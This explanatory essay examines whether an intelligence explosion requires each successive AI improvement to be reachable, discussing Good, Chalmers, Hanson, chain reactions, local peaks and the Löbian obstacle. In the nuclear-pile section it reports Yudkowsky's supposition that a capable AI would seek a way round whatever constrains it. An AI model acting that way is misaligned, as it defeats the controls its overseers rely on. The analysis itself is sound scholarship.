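# Does an intelligence explosion depend on each next improvement being within reach?

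## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its assumption about the next step

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress speeds up and capability rises far above the human level. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the standard argument for it in the 1960s. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since reworked the argument, and it has become a practical matter now that AI systems write code and run experiments to develop their successors. Every version of the argument relies on the assumption that, at each level of ability a system reaches, it can make a further improvement.

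### Good's argument as a chain

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design "even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

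An intelligence explosion requires more than one better machine. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument implicitly repeats one step: system 1 can build system 2, system 2 can build system 3, and so on. Each repetition of this step needs support.

Good's premise supports the link from system 1 to system 2 fairly well. System 1 is better at designing machines than people are, so it can design a machine better than any that people can design, including system 1 itself, which people built. The inference still has a small gap, because a better designer might only produce the same machine sooner or at lower cost. But we can assume the link holds.

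The step from system 2 to system 3 does not follow from Good's definition. System 2 meets the definition too, but the definition compares machines with humans, so it guarantees only that system 2 designs better than humans do. Suppose people can build machines up to level 10, a level-10 machine can build machines up to level 14, and a level-14 machine can also build only up to level 14. Both machines far outdo people at everything, including design, yet the chain ends at system 2. Ruling this case out requires a further premise that every later system can build something above its own level.

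Good offered no argument for that premise. He asserts in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, and he describes the conclusions in his closing section as primarily his own opinions. He did consider a machine from a science fiction story that refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. That reply addresses whether the machine would be willing to improve itself and assumes that it would be able to. He also thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If true, this helps people reach system 1, but it has no bearing on what system 1 or system 2 can reach afterwards.

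### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to supply the missing premises. He used "AI" for a system of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon after be AI+.
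3. If there is AI+, there will soon after be AI++.

"Soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on producing AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that is easy to improve and yields more intelligent systems when improved. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify. Biological reproduction does not, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Emulating a human brain on a computer doesn't qualify on its own either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. If AI comes from an extendible method, the next step is reachable by definition, so the question is whether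 it will. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough, because this part of the argument only has to reach AI+. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods of their own after that.

Chalmers's move from AI+ to AI++ follows Good's chain of improvements, and it needs a premise that holds at every step. This premise, which he names the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

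His formal version makes it possible to see what the thesis does. Let G(x) be the ability of system x, and let G′(x) be the highest ability of any system that x can create. Chalmers imposes two conditions:

- G′(x) > G(x) for the starting point, which is us. We can create something more able than ourselves.
- For any two systems a and b further down the chain, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system 10% more able than another can create something at least 10% more able than the other can. Chalmers calls this "strict tracking".

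Suppose people create AI₁, which is δ times as able as they are, with δ greater than 1. By strict tracking, the best system AI₁ can create is at least δ times as able as the best system people can create. That system is at least as able as AI₁, since people created AI₁. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ at least δ times as able as itself, AI₂ can do the same, and after n generations ability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if each is 10% more able than the last, and seven if each is twice as able.

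Only the condition G′(x) > G(x) is directly about whether a step is reachable, and Chalmers imposes it once, at the start. Strict tracking is about the size of the gain, but it also makes every later step reachable if the first one is, because it implies that the ratio of G′ to G never falls as ability rises. Each later system can then improve on itself by at least the same proportion as the first.

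Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose every system can create at most something nine-tenths as able as itself. The ability of the best system it can create is then strictly proportional to its own, but each generation is worse than the one before. Chalmers lists a similar case, a "failure of takeoff" in which humans cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves, among the obstacles to his argument. He also gives an example of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Proportionality fails here although every system can build a better one, and ability never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Refuting the proportionality thesis therefore does not by itself show that any step is out of reach.

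Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is a comparison between people. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, he suggests, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that one point on a curve cannot show that the curve keeps rising. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

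Chalmers can answer the complaint about design ability, since his formal version works for any capacity that can be used to increase itself, and G could stand for programming skill. Thorstad replies that the example then fails in another way, because it is not obvious that the systems Turing designed could design anything. The complaint about a single moment is harder to answer. Chalmers requires the thesis to hold only for one suitable class of systems, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires, perhaps a hundred. That is a much weaker claim than "always", but it still covers perhaps a hundred steps, and the evidence comes from only one. Chalmers later wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused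 on them.

Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher put to him at a discussion in Berkeley. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, the teacher argued, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers doubts that we can train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, since the human brain may impose limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if only one succeeds, the reason must be some fact about designing AI that is not true of teaching.

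### What counts as within reach

Chalmers counts a shortage of energy or money as a defeater, so he sets such shortages aside in his conclusion. He concedes that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, because one could equally say that a system without the resources never had the capacity. To judge whether the next improvement will actually arrive, it makes more sense to count ability, resources and time together, as the terms below do.

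| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | The process in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable version or successor, which then does the same | A model writes training code for its successor, which writes training code for the model after it |
| Reachable improvement | An improvement that a system can find, build and confirm with the ability, resources and time it has now | A model devises a faster training method and verifies it on chips its developer already owns |
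| Gap | The ability, effort or resources needed to get from one improvement to the next | A better training method is ten thousand experiments away |
| Barrier | A gap that the system cannot cross at all from its current position | The better method depends on an idea that this system would never hit on, however long it searched |
| Delay | A gap that the system can cross, slowly | The ten thousand experiments fit on the available chips but take two years |
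| Increasing returns | The condition in which doubling ability more than doubles the rate of further improvement | A system twice as able improves three times as fast |

Whether a gap before the next improvement stops progress depends on the system's starting point. With more chips or a different kind of system, the same gap might only delay progress.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define "recursive self-improvement". Ord uses the term very broadly, even for cases where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns that idea into a test. To pass, the successor must make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than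 its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. Reaching a fixed level more easily is not enough, because a model that can reproduce last year's model at half the cost may still need as much work as ever to make this year's improvement. The broad sense in the table is safer here because it does not assume that the process continues or speeds up.

### Three questions

When Good says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumes answers to three separate questions: whether the system can reach the next step, how long that step takes, and whether the steps add up to an explosion.

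Even if no barrier puts the next improvement out of reach, we know very little about how fast intelligence would grow. Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same growth would take 20 years.

The time each step takes can matter even when the steps are identical. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months. Ten doublings fit into just under four years, and in the idealised model infinitely many fit into four. At a fixed two years each, ten doublings take twenty years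 and growth is only exponential. Ord calls the time taken by one round of improvement the generation time, and shows that growth cannot pass every finite level by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero.

Early success also does not establish how much total improvement will follow. Ord notes that an ascent may stall early because of limitations in the AI that began it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving systems, similarly argues that demonstrated gains in a system's ability to improve systems over a limited number of generations need not imply sustained acceleration.

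Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this directly to Good. The explosion may not follow, they argue, if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where a gain in research ability adds enough future research productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, the loop is not there yet. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the recent figure at around 9% and rising. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much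 stronger condition than the one meant here.)

Forecasters care about these questions because what happens after AI takes over AI research depends on the answers. Progress might stall at a barrier not far above the human level, continue steadily from one reachable step to the next, or keep accelerating. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as open possibilities and say that nobody knows at what point friction will start to slow the automation of AI research. AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Even steady progress could be hard to handle. Ord observes that if automation only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

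## The fuel station analogy and other analogies of increasing returns

A car journey shows why growing ability does not guarantee that the next improvement is within reach. A driver sets out on a long road where each fuel station sells more fuel than the last. The car will still stop if the next station is farther away than the fuel in the tank can carry it, however much fuel that station sells.

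Each station stands for an improvement to an AI system. The fuel stands for what that improvement adds to the system's capacity to make further ones, and the distance to the next station stands for the gap to the next improvement. Rising fuel sales are only a loose analogy for increasing returns, because increasing returns concern the rate of improvement and the analogy doesn't specify the car's speed.

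The blog post *Local maximum* (2026) uses a similar analogy for a different purpose. It compares AI progress to a car that always seems about to run out of fuel until "a petrol station emerges out of the mist". The stations are breakthroughs, such as reinforcement learning, that nobody can plan for. The post is about whether another station will appear, regardless of how much fuel each one sells.

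### The condition for never stopping

Measure fuel in kilometres of range. Let Fᵢ be the fuel the driver buys at station i, and gᵢ the distance from station i to the next one. The car arrives at the first station with an empty tank, and the tank can hold any amount. The car never stops if, for every station n,

F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ ≥ g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ.

The total fuel collected so far must be enough to cover the whole distance from the start to the next station. Unused fuel carries over, so the car can cross a gap longer than its latest purchase would cover. But the car can't use fuel from stations it hasn't reached, so this condition must hold at every station.

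| Road | Fuel at the first four stations (km) | First four gaps (km) | Range on leaving station 4 (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 130 | Never stops, if the pattern continues |
| B | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 50, 150, 450, 1,350 | 850 | Stops 500 km short of station 5 |
| C | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 50, 50, 50, 5,000 | 1,350 | Stops 3,650 km short of station 5 |

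On road A the fuel never increases. Each station supplies enough for 10 km more than the next gap requires, so the car can keep going forever. But the journey is not explosive, because the hundredth stretch of road is just like the first.

On road B, the fuel doubles at every station while the gaps triple. The car reaches stations 2, 3 and 4 with 50, 100 and 50 km of range to spare, so the driver gets little warning. A record of fuel sales alone would show steady doubling until the car ran out. A record of how much each AI system improved on the last has the same weakness, because it leaves out how hard the next improvement will be.

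All but one of the gaps on Road C are easy to cross. The first six stations together sell 6,300 km of range, more than the 5,250 km of road leading to station 7, but the car cannot reach two of them because they lie beyond a 5,000 km gap. If that gap came after station 6 instead, the car would cross it with 1,050 km of range to spare.

Increasing returns are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the car to keep going. They still help, because a car that collects more fuel can cross a longer gap. If most gaps stay at 50 km and the fuel keeps doubling, the reserve soon becomes so large that only a vastly longer gap could end the trip.

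### A long chain of uncertain steps

AI developers don't know what gaps lie ahead. Suppose an explosion takes 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the hundred or so steps that Chalmers's argument might need, it is about 0.6%. For an even chance of completing a hundred steps, each would need a 99.3% chance of success.

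But the steps are probably not independent, because they depend on some of the same facts, such as how much computing power is available and how much further current training methods can be improved. If one such fact determined whether every step succeeded, a 95% chance for each step would mean a 95% chance for all 20. At the other extreme, if no two steps could fail together, the twenty 5% chances of failure would add up to 100%, so one step would be certain to fail. A 95% chance per step is therefore compatible with any overall chance from zero to 95%.

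Multiplying gives the right answer even without independence if each figure is the chance of taking a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. But then there is no reason to expect the figure to stay at 95%. Success may be evidence that later steps will succeed too. If the chance starts at 19/20 and rises to 20/21 after one success, 21/22 after two, and so on, the product for 20 steps is 19/39, or 49%. Success may also use up the easy improvements. If the chance drops by one percentage point at each step, from 95% to 76%, the product is about 4%. The calculation still shows that confidence about each step separately is a poor guide to confidence about all of them.

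### Where a car differs from a research project

A car burns its fuel, but a system that uses its ability to make an improvement still has that ability afterwards. If fuel worked this way, the driver would no longer need enough for the whole road so far. The total collected would only have to match the longest single gap. On road B the car would then cross the fourth gap, with 1,500 km of range against 1,350. If the pattern continued it would stop one station later, with 3,100 against 4,050. On road C it would still stop at the fourth gap. The fuel model thus exaggerates the danger from a series of moderate gaps, but a single very large one is as serious as before. (Research does use up some things, such as money and time on computer chips, and for those the original condition is the better one.)

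A car with an empty tank also stays where it is, whereas researchers whose idea has failed can try another. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, allowing a second independent attempt at each step would raise the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 95%. If ability instead sets the speed of work, a total of 1,500 on road C means progress of 1,500 km a year. The fourth gap then no longer stops progress but takes three years and four months to cross, compared with 12 days for a 50 km gap at the same speed.

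More work helps only if that kind of work can eventually succeed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on itself repeatedly does not start an explosion, because the compiler runs faster but has no new ways to speed up programs. He also suggests that mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice.

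According to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, larger gains in one generation do not necessarily make the next one come sooner, and the growing effort needed to check that a change is an improvement may limit long-run growth. Progress could therefore slow down without ever reaching a barrier.

The analogy also simplifies by assuming a single road. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies three feedback loops, in which AI can develop better software, design better chips and, together with robots, build more chips. A developer that runs out of ideas for software may still gain from better chips. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* similarly argues that small gains in hardware, learning, code and organisation could combine into a mild form of superintelligence despite diminishing returns at each level. If three independent routes past a gap each have a 63% chance of working,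 the chance that at least one works is about 95%. But the routes may share a gap. If they all need large experiments, a shortage of computing power would block all of them.

Having many chances helps most with starting an intelligence explosion, because only one attempt has to succeed. For the explosion to continue, the system must get past every gap on at least one route. Yudkowsky notes that AI designs keep entering new territory, either by searching more possibilities than any equally intelligent predecessor or by being more intelligent than any predecessor that searched as many. None had set off an explosion when he wrote, so he gave the next design to enter new territory much less than a 50% chance of starting one. He thought it much more likely that some design would do so over the following decades.

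Outside help can also get the car to the first station. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an AI system contributes little to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people, so human researchers have to bring it to that point. But he also imagines an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science more deeply and broadly than human designers ever did. He argues that if that system could not build something better than itself, people could not do so either. Human help therefore matters most near the human level and much less at the later steps that an explosion requires.

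Chip makers can keep supplying more computing power regardless of how much the AI system gained from its latest idea, and the extra power may eventually bring the next improvement within reach. While the system waits for new chips, though, the pace of progress depends on the chip makers rather than on the feedback loop.

### Hanson's "city-ularity"

The economist Robin Hanson parodied the argument for an explosion by applying it to cities. *Is The City-ularity Near?* begins with an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, since people pay to be near others they expect to deal with. Yet the organisation dates largely from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands in depth why it works.

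Suppose some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. Making one part of a city more efficient attracts more people, which raises the gain from improving other parts, "in a grand spiral of bigger gains". The designers earn trillions, invest the money in better theories and designs, and eventually build a war machine and enslave everyone else.

The spiral has increasing returns, yet nobody worries about it. Hanson says this is because we don't believe in a super-theory of cities that someone could find in a flash of insight. Cities work well because people have got many details right. Every change has costs, and anyone building a city from scratch would have to know in advance which changes are good. He thinks minds also have many parts that depend on one another in intricate ways, and that they improve best gradually.

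In terms of the road, Hanson grants the rising fuel sales in his parody but denies that the car can make one enormous leap. He doesn't dispute that the next station is within reach, since he accepts that cities and minds can both improve by small steps and holds that most innovation comes from many small gains. The parody is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects a single insight to produce superintelligence, but a much weaker one to anyone who expects AI systems to quickly make a long series of modest improvements.

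Commenters on the post pointed to several differences between cities and AI. Building a new city requires moving millions of tons of material, while a new AI design requires much less, so AI developers can take bolder steps. A city is also worth little until people move there, which takes time. And although living in a great city may help planners think, they still have human brains, so a better city does little to improve the design of the next one. This last difference seems the most important, because an improved AI system can itself design its successor.

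One commenter replied that a better AI design is also worthless until someone runs it on hardware and persuades many others to use it. Another cited New Songdo, a city that developers in South Korea built from scratch, as evidence that builders can raise the capital for such a project and keep much of the gain, but don't know how to make a dramatically better city. On this view, the obstacle is finding the next step. AI developers have an advantage over planners here, because they can try a new training method on a small model in days, while the faults of a street plan may take decades to appear. Quick tests make a better design easier to find and confirm, if one exists.

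### Nuclear chain reactions

The comparison between thought and a nuclear chain reaction is older than Good's argument. Turing (1950) likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but if the pile is large enough it may keep growing until the pile is destroyed. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average, but that in a few minds one idea may lead to a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical". The passage is about ideas that lead to ideas and does not discuss machines that build machines. Turing did not claim it was a convincing argument, and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

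Yudkowsky uses a real nuclear pile, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. One neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. If k is below 1, the total including the first neutron is 1/(1 − k). *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, compares a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. At 0.9994, a single neutron leads to about 1,667 neutrons in all before the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the value in Fermi's experiment, the number keeps growing as long as k stays there. The neutron level doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

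A tiny change in k can thus determine whether a process dies out or grows without limit. Yudkowsky applies this pattern to AI and describes three possibilities. If k is well below 1, AI systems get so little from reinvesting their work that nothing much happens. If it is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy. If it is far above 1 and each round is quick, the result is an explosion.

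The comparison assumes that each step is as achievable as the last, which is the point in doubt for AI. Each neutron in the pile met the same kinds of atoms as the neutron before it, so k hardly changed from one generation to the next during Fermi's short experiment. This corresponds to road A in the car analogy, with the same fuel and the same gap every time. Chalmers's proportionality thesis makes a similar assumption, that the proportional gain doesn't shrink at later steps. For uranium, physics explains why k stays nearly constant. No comparable theory exists for AI, and each improvement a system makes changes what is left to find. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a more recent account on the website If Anyone Builds It, concedes that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

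Yudkowsky writes of the comparison, "No argument by analogy is intended". He also names a difference that makes AI more likely to get past an obstacle. Uranium bricks do not try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod inserted into the pile, whereas a capable AI system would look for a way round whatever was holding it back. Whether it found one would depend on the obstacle.

The pile also shows the difference between the size of a step and the time it takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, from the further decay of fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep going, so it took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. Ord took the term "generation time" partly from chain reactions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also gives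 the more familiar example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

A common objection to all these analogies is that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* replies that the limit need not be low. A bullet has a maximum speed, but it still goes through skin. This refutes the claim that limits make an explosion harmless, but it gives no reason to think that the limit for AI is high, since a process has a limit whether it stalls at the second step or the hundredth.

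People sometimes also infer from nuclear weapons that AI will arrive just as abruptly. In 1940 no one had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, attributes this jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different strength with nothing in between, and sees no obvious equivalent in AI. She argues that critical mass had little to do with the jump, since older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The history is a better example of a gap than of runaway growth. No series of improvements to TNT would have led to the atomic bomb, which weapon designers could develop only after physicists discovered fission in 1938.

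## Ways the next improvement can be out of reach

AI developers and their systems could be unable to reach a much better design even though it is physically possible, like weapon designers who had only TNT to improve. They might be starting from the wrong place, or every small change might make the system worse. The system might lack an ability that the next step requires, or nobody might be able to recognize a better design. Whether such an obstacle stops progress or only delays it depends largely on what else the developers can try.

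### The wrong starting point

Chalmers uses the term "failure of takeoff" for the case in which minds more intelligent than ours are possible, but we are not intelligent enough to build them. He distinguishes this from the case in which human minds are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. A failure of takeoff could also happen later, if people built a system more intelligent than themselves but, say, the fifth system in the chain could not build a better one.

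His reply relies on two arguments that human-level AI is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The brain also appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer and then improve the emulation.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem for the argument from evolution. Intelligent life may arise on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them. Evolution's success here is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence. Chalmers takes this seriously enough to rely mainly on emulation and only secondarily on evolution. But people would still have to improve the emulated brain to get past the human level, and for that step he claims only a "prima facie reason".

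Selmer Bringsjord argues that AI cannot reach superintelligence because ordinary computers can compute only what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, and such a machine can never create one that computes more. Chalmers answers that this limit, even if real, would not prevent superintelligence, which doesn't require a new class of machine. If human brains also compute only what a Turing machine can, then everything from a mouse to Einstein fits within that class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of it.

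A failure of takeoff means that the next improvement is out of reach from the current position, which can change. Even if people could never design a better mind than their own, they could run human-level AI faster and in greater numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, a speed-up of about 160 million times. He considers it many levels beyond us even if its methods of thinking are no better than ours. It would also be far better placed to find the next design. For a civilisation that can keep adding computing power and knowledge, a failure of takeoff is therefore more likely to be temporary than permanent.

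### Local peaks

Designers usually change an existing design, test the result, keep it if it is better, and repeat. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, because they picture each design as a point on a landscape whose height represents how well the design works. The climb ends at a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse, even if a far better design lies across a valley of worse ones.

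Suppose a system scores 10 on some test, and its designers are considering three changes with these effects:

| Changes made | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

The designers can make the changes in six orders, but only two of them, A–B–C and C–B–A, raise the score at every step. B does harm on its own, and A and C do harm together unless B is already in place. If A and B together scored only 11, and B and C together only 10, no order would work. Designers who made one change at a time and kept only improvements would stop at 12 or 11 and never find the design that scores 20.

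Daniel Weinreich and colleagues measured a real landscape this way in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006). They studied five mutations affecting a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together, the five raise resistance to one antibiotic about 100,000-fold, and they can occur in 120 different orders. The researchers compared resistance across the 32 possible combinations of the mutations, and counted an order as accessible to natural selection only if every mutation in it increased resistance. Only 18 of the 120 orders were accessible, because four of the five mutations failed to increase resistance in some combinations.

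The result is not evidence about AI, because nobody has measured the landscape of AI designs and natural selection cannot plan ahead as a designer can. But the method makes the idea of accessibility precise by specifying a starting point, a destination and a rule for moving between them. Evolution could also still reach the resistant enzyme despite the 102 blocked orders, since it needs only one open order.

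Chalmers thinks a series of improvements in intelligence is unlikely to get stuck, because designs for minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and there are an enormous number of paths between them. A designer needs to find only one change that helps in order to continue.

His argument works better for a single design than for a long climb. Suppose a design has n features that a designer can switch on or off, and every design's score is random. A design is a local peak only if it outscores all n of its neighbours, the designs that differ from it in one feature. The chance of that is 1/(n + 1), which is one in six with five features and one in 1,001 with a thousand. But designs that score well have fewer better neighbours, and each step up roughly halves the number remaining, so even with a thousand features a climb typically ends within about ten steps. Real climbs should go much further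 than this, because similar designs usually perform similarly. How much further depends on how scores vary across designs, not just on the number of features.

Designers can also do what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", which means going straight to a promising area some distance away. In the harder version of the example, designers who had already made change A could add B and C together and go from 12 to 20. But the number of designs to search grows quickly with distance. A design with a thousand features has a thousand neighbours one change away, 499,500 two changes away, and about 2.6 × 10²³ ten changes away. To leap that far, designers need some theory for predicting which designs are promising. They can also cross a valley one step at a time by accepting a temporary loss. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, does this by keeping weaker versions that later versions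 can build on.

A local peak therefore blocks only searches limited to small, immediate improvements. It delays other searches, and the delay can become hopelessly long if the valley is wide and nothing indicates what lies beyond it. Chalmers allows that some designs may be unreachable by either climbing or leaping, but he expects the two methods to take AI far beyond the human level.

### Abilities the next step requires

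In the 1940s von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complex.

John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints, and a controller that operates both. The machine also carries a blueprint of all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate this blueprint, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy. It attaches the other copy to the new machine so that it can reproduce too. If a random change to the blueprint adds a useful function, the descendants inherit it, so complexity can increase from one generation to the next.

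Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar "introspection threshold" for large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults, which doesn't require consciousness.

Zhang and colleagues' formal argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable procedure that works on a program's code, some program applies that procedure to its own code. They choose a procedure with three parts: f_T simulates a program for at most T steps, V evaluates the result, and M modifies the code based on that evaluation. By the theorem, some program ω computes M(V(f_T(ω))), a modified version of ω. Running the new version can produce another, and so on. The simulation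 needs the T-step limit because it might otherwise never finish.

They conjecture that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with such an architecture. Two theorems support the conjecture. According to the first, a program with the architecture can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of modifications. According to the second, which is roughly the converse, any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a description of its whole working body and an interpreter that can read and carry out that description.

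These theorems do not put the next improvement out of reach of current AI. An intelligence explosion does not require a system that can become any program, since a system that could never alter a tenth of its code might still improve enormously by changing the rest. The word "self-contained" also matters, because AI systems usually improve with outside help. A model can write training code for its successor without a model of itself, and the training then sets billions of numbers inside the successor that nobody understands in detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture does not guarantee better performance, and that Kleene's theorem alone does not show that current LLMs fall below the threshold.

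Zhang and colleagues assess LLMs by reviewing other researchers' experiments and report none of their own. Models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they sometimes make the answers worse. Studies disagree about whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a different model can. The Gödel Agent, another program that rewrites its own code, can change the code that calls its language model but not the model itself. An LLM's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are also far too many to fit in the text it can read at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs have only "quasi-introspection", which is partial and unreliable.

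The early stalling is what we would expect below an introspection threshold, but a simpler explanation is that models may lack a good way to test their answers, rather than a complete model of themselves. This explanation fits if they fail to correct themselves mainly when they lack outside feedback. The size of the weights is not decisive either, because a system can run a training program that changes all the weights without having to read each one.

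Igor Aleksander similarly claimed that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a greater intelligence. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce intelligence without that knowledge, by routes quite different from the human one. If his reply works for human designers, it should also work for AI designers.

Other ability thresholds surely exist, since a mouse could never improve a computer chip. Such a threshold stops a system working alone, but only delays one that can get the missing ability from tools, other AI systems or (near the human level) people.

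### No reliable test of improvement

A developer may already have a better system and not know it. The strictest test is to prove that the system is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

A system that requires proof before it acts has trouble establishing that its successor's reasoning is sound. Suppose the system acts only on statements it can prove in a formal theory T, and its successor would follow the same rule. To trust the successor in general, the system would have to prove in T that everything provable in T is true. That means proving "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. But Löb's theorem says that whenever T proves such a sentence, T also proves φ itself. If T proved all of these sentences, it would therefore prove every statement, including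 the false ones.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. A system can still verify a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor can verify only one that uses an even weaker theory, so each generation loses some of the original system's logical strength.

The Löbian obstacle is a barrier only to a system that requires a general proof. A system can often prove something narrower, such as that a faster routine gives the same outputs as the old one. Working self-improving systems have given up on proof and rely on tests. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement, but an explosion could proceed even if developers overlooked most improvements.

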